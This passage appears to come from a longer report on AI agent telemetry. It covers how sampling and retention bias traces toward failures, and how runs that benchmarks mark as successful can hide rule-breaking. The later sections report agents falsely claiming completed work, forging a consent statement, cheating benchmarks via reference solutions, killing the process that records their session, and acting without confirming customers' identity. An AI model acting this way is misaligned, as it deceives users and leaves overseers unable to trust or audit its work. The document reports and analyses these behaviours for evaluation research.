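Suppose the shop records OpenTelemetry's default fields, exports only metadata and stores its traces in LangSmith. Its tail sampler keeps every trace with an error, every trace longer than a minute and a random 10% of the rest. An automation rule keeps errors for the full 180 days. The shop chose the sampler's settings and the automation rule itself, and everything else follows the defaults.

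The table compares the kettle refund with another in which the payment service times out and the agent gives up.

| Step | Kettle refund (success) | Payment timeout (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Spans with tool names, times and token counts; nothing that marks success | Similar spans, plus the error type "timeout" and the status ERROR |
| Export | No complaint, order details or reply | No complaint, order details or reply, but the error type is included |
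| Sampling | One chance in ten of being kept | Always kept |
| Retention | 14 days, if the sampler kept it | 180 days |
| Review | Adds one to a count of refunds | Adds to the error rate, may trigger an alert, and appears in searches for errors |

Export removes the same text from the successful run and the failed run, and the failed run's record gains only an error type and a status. But sampling and retention come later and depend on that status, so they account for most of the difference between the two records.

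If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and 10 of them end in errors like this one, the sampler keeps all 10 failures and about 99 of the 990 successes. After six months, LangSmith will hold 180 days of failures, or 1,800 traces, but only 14 days of successes, or 1,386 traces. Failures will outnumber successes in the store, although the agent succeeds 99 times for every failure. This is because a failure is 10 times as likely as a success to be sampled, and the store covers about 13 times as many days of failures.

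An analyst can correct for the sampling only for the last two weeks of records, because no records of older successes are left. If the agent's refunds started going wrong in June and somebody noticed in August, the shop could read the errors from June but would have no record of a successful refund from that month to compare them with.

A refund for the wrong kettle would produce no error, so the software would treat it exactly like the successful refund in the table.

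### When the operator keeps the text

AI agents can leave a much fuller record than ordinary software, which records only the steps that a programmer chose to log. At each step, an agent's language model receives the conversation so far as text, including the results of earlier tool calls, and writes out its next action.

OpenTelemetry's opt-in attribute for input messages holds this whole history. If the shop had switched it on, the input to the last model call in the kettle run would probably include the complaint, the curtains, the email search, the kettle order and the payment. Nobody would have had to predict that the comparison between kettle and curtains would matter. The record might not show why the agent rejected the curtains, since the model may not have written down a reason, but a reader with both texts could make a good guess.

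Some operators keep records of this kind. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes how companies can send themselves a full audit trail from Claude in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, including prompts and tool inputs and outputs. Kovrr gave five coding agents the same task with telemetry switched on, and four recorded the shell commands they ran and the resulting output. An operator who combined such a record with Langfuse's indefinite storage could study an ordinary success years later in as much detail as a failure.

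That is the best evidence that agent telemetry need not neglect success. It shows that the gap comes largely from settings an operator can change. The record would still cover only the agent's side of the work. Kovrr points out that a trace shows what the agent tried to do, while other systems hold the evidence of what happened. The shop would need the payment service's records to confirm that the customer received £34.

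Full records take up a lot of storage, partly because they repeat the same text. Suppose each step of a run adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the trace stores the whole history again at every model call. After ten steps, the conversation is 10,000 tokens long, but the trace contains 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens. After 100 steps, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the trace about five million. An operator could avoid most of this repetition by storing only the final history, as long as the agent hadn't shortened it along the way.

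In Kovrr's test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced 2.7 megabytes of telemetry for a four-step task, about as many characters as five ordinary novels, although much of it is presumably formatting. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), a post from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, calls a coding agent's telemetry "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and impossible to make sense of. It recommends filtering the data, so operators who start by recording everything may soon choose what to drop.

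### Who reads the ordinary runs

An operator who records all the text and deletes none of it still has the problem of reading it. A person who spends five minutes on each trace can read about 90 in a working day, while the shop's agent completes 990 refunds. Reading ten random traces a day would take less than an hour, but somebody would have to decide it was worth doing on a day when nothing had gone wrong.

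Manuals describe what tracing products do by default, but not how many teams change the defaults or read runs that raised no alert. LangChain expects many traces to get no meaningful use and sets its pricing accordingly, but it gives no figures. Surveys of people who build agents, such as LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, are a better source on how common tracing is. Even a team that traces every step may open a trace only after an alert or a complaint, so a high rate of tracing wouldn't show that anyone studies successful runs.

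The companies that store traces are in a better position to measure this. Datadog keeps every application trace that somebody has viewed for the life of the account, so it must already record which traces were viewed, and it could count how many of those contained no error.

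## What can failures alone not tell us?

An engineer at the shop finds that in four out of five stored failures, the agent retried a tool call that had gone wrong. To judge whether retries contribute to failure, the engineer also needs to know how often the agent retries in runs that go well, and the stored failures don't include those runs.

### One file of failures, three explanations

Say the agent made 10,000 runs, 200 of them failed, and 160 of the failures contain a retry. The file gives the probability that a failed run contains a retry, written P(retry | failure), where the bar means "given". It is 160/200, or 80%. To judge whether retries are dangerous, the engineer needs the reverse, P(failure | retry), the share of runs with a retry that fail. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two:

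P(failure | retry) = P(retry | failure) × P(failure) / P(retry)

The file supplies the first term on the right, and a simple count of runs supplies the second, 200/10,000 or 2%. The term underneath is the share of all runs that contain a retry:

P(retry) = P(retry | failure) × P(failure) + P(retry | success) × P(success)

Since 98% of runs succeed, this depends almost entirely on P(retry | success), which nobody can get from failures.

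The engineer also needs something to compare the answer with. The risk ratio divides the failure rate of runs with a retry by the failure rate of runs without one. At 1, the two kinds of run fail equally often. Above 1, runs with a retry fail more often, and below 1 they fail less often. Here are three possible worlds:

| Successes that contain a retry | Failure rate with a retry | Failure rate without | Risk ratio |
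|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 of 8,000 (2.0%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 1 |
| 10% | 160 of 1,140 (14.0%) | 40 of 8,860 (0.45%) | about 31 |
| 95% | 160 of 9,470 (1.7%) | 40 of 530 (7.5%) | about 0.22 |

Every row is consistent with the same 200 failures. In the first row, the retries are irrelevant, while in the second, the engineer has found something important. In the third, runs without a retry fail more than four times as often as runs with one, so switching retries off might well make the agent worse.

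There is a shorter way to calculate the risk ratio. Among the failures, 160 runs have a retry and 40 don't, so the odds of a retry are 4. Dividing 4 by the odds of a retry among all runs gives the risk ratio. In the second row, those odds are 1,140/8,860, so the risk ratio is 31. The engineer therefore wouldn't need traces of successful runs if the shop had a counter of all runs that contained a retry. But somebody would have had to set up the counter in advance, and the engineer only thought of retries after reading the failures.

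The file does show that getting rid of retries could have prevented at most 160 of the 200 failures, because only 160 contain a retry. Engineers also often know the missing number without measuring it. If 160 failed runs had lacked a customer ID that the shop's form requires, engineers would suspect the missing ID without sampling any successes. Much debugging relies on the engineer's knowledge of normal operation in place of the missing data. That knowledge is less dependable for an AI agent, because few people have read its ordinary runs.

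### Errors in runs that succeed

Researchers who have examined both failed and successful runs find that the successful ones contain errors more often than an engineer might guess. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 runs by teams of AI agents for local errors, such as a failed tool call or an invented fact, that had not decided the outcome by themselves. They found at least one in 1,181 of the 1,570 failed runs (75.2%) and in 140 of the 258 successful runs (54.3%). Someone who read only the failed runs could easily blame these errors for the failures, without seeing how often they also occur in successful runs.

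By these counts, 89% of runs with such an error failed, against 77% of runs without, a risk ratio of about 1.2. Even that ratio may be too high, because the figures pool several systems, and one of them, a coding system, contributed 223 failures, no successes and about a quarter of all the errors. The percentages also don't apply to everyday work, since these agents failed 86% of the time.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen show much the same pattern. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 51% of 1,294 successful runs contained a deviation from the expected path or a loop. Deviations were more common in successful runs with concise instructions (46%) than in those with detailed ones (37%). A team that compares this month's failures with successes from before it rewrote its instructions could therefore mistake an effect of the new wording for a cause of failure.

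Retrying a failed tool may not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents retry the same tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeds. But this figure counts errors rather than runs, so runs with retries could still fail more often because they contain more errors.

An engineer can also ask a language model to find the step that went wrong in a failed run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested such judges on 47 failed runs, with 10 successful runs mixed in as decoys. The GPT-6 judges found a mistake in all but one of the failed runs and in 8 of the 10 successful ones. Ten successful runs is a small sample, and the judges may have been right about them, since successful runs do contain mistakes. But a team that shows its judge only failed runs will get a plausible answer nearly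 every time, and won't learn how often the judge also finds mistakes in successful runs.

Experiments on failed runs can reveal more than reading them. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to the point of a local error, corrected it and let the agents continue. In one system, 47% of the runs then succeeded, compared with 1% when the agents continued without the correction. The correction made much less difference in another system, where 49% succeeded with it and 42% without it.

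They also replayed successful runs. In the system with the biggest rescue effect, 98% of these runs succeeded again without corrections, but only about 92% did with them. The difference is roughly three runs in a sample of 50, so it may be chance. If it is real, for an agent that fails one run in 50, the corrections would rescue about 0.9% of all runs and ruin about 6%. An experimenter with only the failed runs would have seen the rescues and recommended the corrections.

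### Pilots and 244 million flights

Investigators implicate human error in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, a well-known figure of the form P(feature | failure). Such a figure can lead people to assume that human operators make flying less safe. In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, NASA researcher Holbrook (2019) points out that Uber presupposed this in 2016, when it was planning a flying taxi service and wanted "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible".

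Holbrook and other NASA researchers use a thought experiment to show what the figure leaves out. *Learning from what goes well* (Barshi, 2023) bases it on three statistics. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. Human error contributed to 80% of the accidents. Pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights.

| Attributed to human intervention | Accident | No accident | Total |
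|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 310 | 48,799,922 | 48,800,232 |
| No | 78 | 195,199,690 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 388 | 243,999,612 | 244,000,000 |

So for every accident that involved human error, pilots dealt with a malfunction and landed safely on more than 157,000 flights. Barshi concludes that describing safety only through errors and failures ignores the vast majority of human effects on the system.

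The table makes that point vividly, but it can't be used to compare risks, because a risk ratio needs the same feature in both columns and these columns count different acts. The 310 are accidents to which somebody's error contributed, while the 48.8 million are flights on which pilots coped with a faulty aircraft. Treated as risks, the figures give 6.4 accidents per million flights in the top row and 0.4 in the second, which would suggest, absurdly, that human intervention makes flying 16 times as dangerous.

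A row for malfunctions alone is possible, but its accident figure would come from only 26 accidents, chosen because they involved the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path. The 20% comes from trained observers on ordinary flights and appears in the FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, by a joint group from the US aviation regulator and the industry. The group found malfunctions were a factor in four of the 26 accidents, or 15%. Together, the two figures give a risk ratio of about 0.7, as if malfunctions made flights slightly safer, but the group warns that its percentages don't represent accidents in general.

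*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that about 80% of more than 4,500 observed flights contained at least one crew error. If errors occur on 80% of safe flights and in 80% of accidents, the risk ratio is 1, and the well-known 80% figure for accidents is not evidence that crew errors make accidents more likely.

The observers counted any deviation from what the crew or airline intended, including a missed callout, while accident investigators name errors that contributed to a crash. Merritt and Klinect report that about a quarter of errors led to another error or an unsafe state of the aircraft. Counting only those errors would lower the figure for safe flights and raise the risk ratio, but it is unclear by how much, because accident investigators and cockpit observers apply different tests.

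Barshi has other objections to the inputs. In his view, human limitations are behind 100% of accidents, human capabilities are behind 100% of successful flights, and pilots intervene in some way on every flight. If so, the second row of the table is empty, there is no risk ratio to calculate, and whether a pilot intervened can't explain why some flights crash.

Deciding whether to remove pilots requires knowing how many of the 48.8 million flights with malfunctions would have crashed without them. Removing pilots could have prevented at most 310 accidents. If more than about one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have led to an accident with no pilot aboard, removing pilots would have caused more accidents than it prevented. (This assumes that the automatic replacement never errs, but also can't handle any of the malfunctions.) Many malfunctions are minor, such as Merritt and Klinect's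 example of a thrust reverser that doesn't work. So the true proportion could be above or below one in 157,000, and we can't tell which from the accidents or the table.

### Long runs and hard tasks

Even a complete record of successes can mislead. In the earlier example of a million runs, 7% of those with an email search failed, compared with 0.36% of the rest, a risk ratio of about 20. The agent searches by email only when the order number hasn't worked, so those requests were harder from the start, and the high ratio alone doesn't justify forbidding email searches. That decision depends on how often hard requests would fail without the search, which we can't learn from the easy ones.

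The length of coding runs is a well-documented case of the same problem. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. They suggested that operators could save computing power by monitoring runs or stopping them early.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, re-examined the question using 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks. They first compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful ones, and the failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. Then they compared different agents' runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. On 263 of those tasks (63%), the successful runs were longer. They averaged 44.0 steps,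 and the failed runs 39.6.

The first comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, which can skew the result. Suppose an agent gets 900 easy tasks, which take 10 steps each, and 100 hard ones, which take 40 steps each. It fails 1% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 9 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. Failed runs then average 33 steps and successful runs average 12, even though success and failure take the same number of steps within each kind of task. An operator who stopped every run at 30 steps would prevent no failures and lose the 70 hard tasks that the agent would have completed.

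The second comparison is also flawed because it mixes strong and weak agents, as Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge. If stronger agents tend to work longer on a task, successful runs will be longer even if extra steps don't help. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study can't compare an agent's good and bad attempts at the same task.

Mehtiyev and Assunção find the order of an agent's steps more informative than their number. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing, although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. These correlations are across 19 agents, and each agent kept much the same habits whatever the task. One always started editing immediately, while another waited until about the tenth step. Early editing may therefore mainly be a sign of a weak agent, and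 teaching that agent to wait might not help.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that predict, while an agent is working, whether the run will fail. It holds both the agent and the task fixed by using data in which the same agent attempts the same task several times. The usual score is the probability that a program rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

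In their example, one agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happened in each attempt and uses only the task's failure rate scores 0.9 over all 20 attempts. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it rates all ten attempts the same. On larger collections of attempts, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall but still 0.5 within a task.

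Real monitors didn't do much better at the start of a run, scoring between 0.50 and 0.55 on runs of the same task. The signal grew stronger later in the run and for weaker agents, but stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A monitor with an excellent overall score may therefore have learned to recognise hard tasks, which helps in deciding where to spend computing power but not whether to stop a particular run.

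A record of successes needs to include how hard each task was, which is difficult to guess from the task itself. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file and human annotators had expected it to take no more than an hour. Their difficulty was clear only from the pattern of successes and failures. In a record of failures alone, a failure on one of these 12 tasks looks the same as a failure on a task that the 18 other agents solved.

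Such a pattern is rare in everyday work, because each customer asks for a refund only once. The shop would need a substitute for repeated attempts, such as a record of whether the order number matched.

### Learning only from survivors

A team that kept only its successful runs would make the same error in reverse. Every recorded email search would have ended in a correct refund, so the team couldn't tell whether failed runs also included email searches.

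Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, argue for collecting data on successes by retelling the story of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised the Allies in the Second World War on where to add armour to their aircraft. Wald argued for reinforcing the places where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The first idea had been to reinforce the places with holes. However, Wald's shortage of data was the opposite of the one that concerns Holbrook and colleagues, since he could examine the aircraft that survived but not those that were lost.

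Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, has shown how this distorts management advice. Books and courses draw on companies that still exist, and companies that fail drop out of sight. In Krakovsky (2004), an article for Stanford's business school, Denrell tells students that all successful executives have at least one thing in common: they brush their teeth. His more serious example is a seminar on people who had founded several companies, where the speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for ideas that others doubted. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

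This bias exaggerates the benefits of risk-taking most. If 100 cautious firms each make £1 million, and half of 100 bold firms make £5 million each while the other half lose £3 million each and close, the average firm in both groups makes £1 million. But someone who studies only the surviving firms will find that the bold ones make five times as much as the cautious ones.

Denrell describes a second problem besides missing data. People call the same decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it doesn't. An engineer may call an email search resourceful in the successful kettle run and careless in the run that refunded the wrong kettle. Having both traces won't help much if the engineer knows the outcomes before reading them.

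Surfing Complexity compares studying people's adaptations in software work only when they precede an incident to studying lottery winners to find out how to win, when plenty of losers behaved the same way.

### What a case-control comparison can recover

Following 10,000 healthy people to see which 200 fall ill is slow and expensive, so epidemiologists studying rare diseases can use a case-control study instead. They start with people who have the disease (the cases) and compare them with a small sample of people who don't (the controls). An operator can likewise compare failed runs with a small sample of successful ones.

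Take the second world in the retry example, where 10% of successes contain a retry. The shop keeps all 200 failures and 200 successes chosen at random, of which about 20 will contain a retry:

| | Failures | Sampled successes |
|---|---|---|
| With a retry | 160 | 20 |
| Without a retry | 40 | 180 |

The usual measure is the odds ratio. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* gives it as *ad*/*bc*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of cases with and without the feature, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for non-cases. Here the ratio is (160 × 180)/(40 × 20), or 36. All 10,000 runs would also give 36, because taking the same fraction of successes from both rows leaves the ratio unchanged. In the other two worlds, samples of this size would give about 1 and 0.21. So we can use the 400 traces to distinguish three explanations that we could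 not distinguish using the 200 failures alone.

The odds ratio of 36 is somewhat higher than the true risk ratio of 31. The two are close only when failure is rare both with and without the feature, and here 14% of runs with a retry fail. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, defend using the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio with the example of a disease that affects 1% of people without a certain trait and 2.5% of people with it, which gives a risk ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 2.54.

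They also explain the method's main limit, which is that the data don't give the risks themselves. In the table above, 160 of the 180 runs with a retry failed. That is 89%, but only because the shop chose to keep as many successes as failures. If it had kept 2,000 successes, the figure would have been 44%. The true figure across all runs with a retry is 14%.

Software operators can often calculate failure rates even when they store only a sample of successes. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* shows that researchers can recover the risks if they know what fraction of the controls they sampled, but notes that in general they don't. An operator who keeps 200 of 9,800 successes knows that the fraction is one in 49. If 20 of the stored successes had a retry, they represent an estimated 980 successes with a retry. Adding the 160 failures with a retry gives 1,140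 runs, of which 14% failed. A tail sampler's configuration file contains the sampling fraction, so operators can look it up later if someone keeps the old versions.

Another design avoids the approximation. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* describes studies that compare the cases with a sample of the whole population, both ill and healthy. This gives the risk ratio directly, however common the disease is. An operator's equivalent of the population sample is a baseline sample. In the same example, about 46 of 400 random runs would contain a retry and 354 would not. Dividing the odds of a retry among failures, 4, by the odds in the baseline sample, 46/354, again gives about 31.

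Both designs depend on controls that represent the ordinary runs. A tail sampler that keeps slow successes will supply too many with retries, because retrying takes time, and retries will then look safer than they are. (How to draw a proper comparison sample is a question for the design of the record.)

The software also has to record failures and successes in equal detail. If it saves individual steps only after an error, the logs will show a retry in 160 failures and in no successes, even if the agent also retried in most of its successful runs. Studies of disease have a similar problem, since patients may search their memories harder than healthy people do.

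Neither design removes the effect of difficulty. The shop could pair each failure with successes on similarly hard requests, such as a failed refund with successful ones where the order number also didn't match. But it couldn't then use those pairs to find out how much a mismatched number adds to the risk. Because the comparison starts from failures, it is also a poor way to discover a clever recovery that occurs in ten successful runs out of a million.

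Finally, the controls have to be successes. Suppose that 10 of the 200 sampled refunds had gone to the wrong customer without causing an error, and that 8 of those 10 contained a retry, the same proportion as in the known failures. Removing them would leave 190 successes, 12 of them with a retry, and would raise the odds ratio from 36 to 59.

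## Is a run marked successful really a success?

A web server can return status code 200, the standard signal for success, and still send the wrong page. Google counts this as an implicit error. The machine that distributes requests among servers can count error codes, but only an end-to-end test, which checks the whole system from the user's side, can detect wrong content. The refund for the wrong kettle, which the software marks "OK", is also an implicit error.

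### Where the outcome label comes from

Status codes are the easiest outcome labels to get, because every request already has one. But a tool can return a success code and leave out part of the answer. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited tools that AI agents use in biological research. It found 91 failures in which a call seemed to work but information or functions were missing, with no notice to the agent or the user. If the shop's order search returned only a customer's ten latest orders, the agent could mistakenly conclude that the customer had never bought a kettle.

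A coding agent's run is usually marked successful when its code passes tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Tests miss whatever their writers didn't think to check, and they often don't cover security. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed cases of hidden security flaws in agents' work. Agents often made cosmetic changes, such as renaming variables, and left the vulnerable function call in place.

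Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for customer-service agents often compare the final state of the database with the state a correct run should produce. This comparison catches a refund for the wrong item, but not a lie to the customer or a skipped identity check. Somebody must also write down the correct final state in advance, which a shop can't do for requests it hasn't yet received.

These checks can also reject good work. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, describes some checkers that count a task as complete when the robot didn't do it, and others that don't count a completed task because the robot did it in a way the checker doesn't accept.

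Users can rate only what they see. A customer who receives £34 will probably be satisfied whether or not the agent checked the thirty-day rule. If the agent correctly refuses a customer, that customer may give it one star.

The agent's own report is no more reliable. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had agents handle simulated cases for patients who needed care or equipment. Agents clearly claimed the case was complete in 717 closing summaries, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that hadn't reached all the required outcomes. Having a second language model judge the run may not help, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident wording systematically misleads such judges.

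*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incident reports from an agent system in everyday use. Thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of incident, though they stopped 87% from happening again. The best detector was a person reading the output. The reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how many bad outputs readers also missed.

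### Right result, wrong procedure

Three studies from 2026 took runs that a benchmark had marked as successful and examined how the agents had succeeded.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state by breaking the rules on the way. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Each model attempted every task four times. A judge, also GPT-5, then read each transcript alongside the company's policy and asked six questions:

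- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Under the stricter standard, a single "no" turned a success into a failure. GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, so about 27% of its successes were corrupt, and the share was the same on the airline tasks. For Mistral-Large-3, the shares were 76% on the retail tasks and 78% on the airline tasks. Mistral had beaten Kimi on the retail tasks by 68% to 61%, but under the stricter standard Mistral scored 16% and Kimi 27%.

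The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, which is good evidence that the violations were real. But they only read runs the judge had flagged, so they couldn't find violations it had missed. GPT-5 may also have judged its own work leniently.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's trace against them. The paper applies it to 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. AgentPex found at least one rule violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect score.

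Many of these violations were small. Of the 723 violations in Claude's traces, including those from failed runs, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one perfect-score run, AgentPex flagged Claude for making a subjective comment when it told a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Other violations were more serious. Claude skipped a check of its own work 30 times, and o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without confirming the customer's identity. The 83% figure includes both minor and serious violations, so it is a poor guide to how many of the successes were harmful.

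*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which usually have no written procedure to break. The study ran eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, on repair tasks from real open-source projects. Its software, AgentLens, labels each step of a run as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising, then scores the run out of 100 by comparing it with other successful runs at the same task. The researchers call passing runs that scored below 47 "lucky passes", and found 122 among 1,136 passing runs (10.7%). The rate of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

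The largest group of lucky passes, 42 runs, reached a fix by trial and error. Another 41 were incomplete repairs that passed because the tests didn't cover the missing part. In one of these, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the faulty file. A further 19 were short runs in which the agent made a fix but didn't test it, 17 of them by Claude Opus 4.6.

The cutoff of 47 is the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, so the 10.7% depends on a somewhat arbitrary line. AgentLens also needs several successes at the same task for comparison, so it had to leave out 13 of its 60 tasks. An operator that stores only failures couldn't use the method.

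### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the exact rates are out of date. Vasudevan and colleagues published a later measurement in November 2026. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, on 47 simulated cases based on real ones. Ordinary code checked each action for permission and evidence when the agent took it, so the grade didn't depend on a judge's opinion. (A language model did translate the agents' requests into actions that the code could check.)

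Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those successful runs (28%). The share was 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 36% for Claude Opus 5, which completed the most cases. It also rose with difficulty, from 11% of successful runs on the lightest cases to 45% on the hardest.

Another audit, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), examined 3,810 passing runs for cheating, where the agent had exploited a weakness in the test, often by finding the reference solution. On one coding benchmark, the researchers confirmed cheating in 73% of the compared tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed, 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1, and none for GPT-6 Astra. They don't credit the drop to better behaviour, because the newer models may have had less access to the solutions. The results give no reason to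 assume that a newer model's successes involve more or less cheating than an older one's.

In contrast, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 95% to 99% of successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks broke none of the rules in its policy check. With a filter for forbidden actions switched off, 10 of 189 successful runs contained a violation. On these tasks, a forbidden change to the database usually also produces the wrong final state, so the benchmark marks the run as a failure. But the paper cites Yu and colleagues, who found violations in 17 of 98 successful runs by a smaller model.

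| Study | What counts against a success | Share of successes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-Verified Self-Training, filter off | A breach of an encoded airline rule | 5% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Disorderly, incomplete or untested work | 11% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Missing permission or evidence, or a forbidden action | 28% |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 | Any of six faults in action or communication | 27% |
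| Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Any breach of an extracted rule, including format and style | 83% |

The models and tasks differ, but much of the range probably comes from differences in the middle column. Researchers have to decide which rules matter before they can say what share of an agent's successes are genuine.

### What a status rule throws away

Suppose 50 of the shop's 990 daily runs without an error went wrong in a way the software didn't detect, and another 50 went well because the agent adapted, as in the kettle run. These numbers are invented, but the studies suggest the first is plausible. The shop would then have 60 failures a day, and the error status would identify 10 of them.

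With the sampling and retention settings described earlier, the shop has records of 1,800 errors, about 70 hidden failures and about 70 useful adaptations after six months. Hidden failures are five times as common as errors in the shop's work, but its records contain about 26 errors for every hidden failure. If the shop drops its random sample to save money, it loses every example of hidden failures and useful adaptations.

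The shop can't separate the adaptations from the hidden failures when deciding which runs to keep, because they all have the same label. It could relabel them later with a better check, such as comparing each refund with the item in the complaint, but only if it still had the traces. An operator who deletes runs by status therefore depends on the original labels being correct.

The sampling rule that keeps slow runs may retain some hidden failures. In Vasudevan and colleagues' study, successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for clean ones. Most of that gap probably reflects harder cases, as with the long coding runs, since the difference was only six steps when the same model attempted the same case. A sampler that keeps long runs would still keep a larger share of the rule-breaking runs than of the clean ones.

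Occasionally the agent damages the record of its own run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a run in which an agent killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. The paper's safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across its runs, none of which was necessary for the task and three-quarters of which were irreversible.

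### Adaptation or violation?

Cao, Sharma, Vasudevan and their colleagues count a departure from procedure as a defect, but Hollnagel thinks such departures are part of why work usually succeeds. By his account, training an agent to score perfectly on AgentPex might remove some of what makes the agent useful.

Some of the evidence supports him. Sahoo and colleagues describe roughly 53% of passing runs as efficient but atypical, meaning the agent worked in an orderly way but took a different path from most other successes. They also classed 15 of their 122 lucky passes as valid alternative approaches, and excluding these lowers the lucky rate to 9.4%.

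One of Cao and colleagues' cases is more striking. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused, also refused to change the flight, and then offered her a new booking, which the policy permitted. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because the database hadn't changed. If the agent had been able to finish, the benchmark would have recorded a failure. (The judge had also faulted GPT-5 for trying to transfer her to a human after she refused, which was a fair complaint.)

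The patient-advocacy results are harder to defend as adaptation. Hollnagel explains adjustments by shortages of time and information, but these agents usually had plenty of steps left. In successful runs with a permission breach, the median first breach came 42% of the way through. In a case about a mobility scooter, all 16 runs that reached the required outcomes included a false statement on a consent form. Claude Opus 5, for example, ticked a box saying the patient had reviewed when his consent would end and how to withdraw it. It had never asked him, although he would have answered, and no gap in the instructions forced it to improvise.

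The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Hollnagel means rules that don't fit the situation, while many of the rules in these evaluations fitted well. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent's disobedience is a feature or a bug, and suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from advice. That would help, but developers would have to know in advance when a rule will stop making sense. Someone reading a finished run can instead ask three questions about the agent's departure from a rule.

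A nurse who skips a step may be held responsible, but an agent loses nothing if a customer pays too much. A departure from procedure is easier to accept if the person who bears the risk of a mistake knows about the departure and has agreed to it.

**Did the rule serve a purpose in this case?** The shop asks for an order number so that the agent finds the right purchase. In the kettle run, the number brought up an order for curtains, and the agent found the right purchase through the email search instead.

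A run that succeeded once might not succeed again. For example, the email search may fail for a customer who has bought two kettles. To learn how often it fails, a reader needs other runs with the same departure, including those that ended well.

### The skipped calculator

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had instructions to use a calculator tool, but 11 times it did the arithmetic itself. In one case, it correctly told the customer that $248 + $259 = $507.

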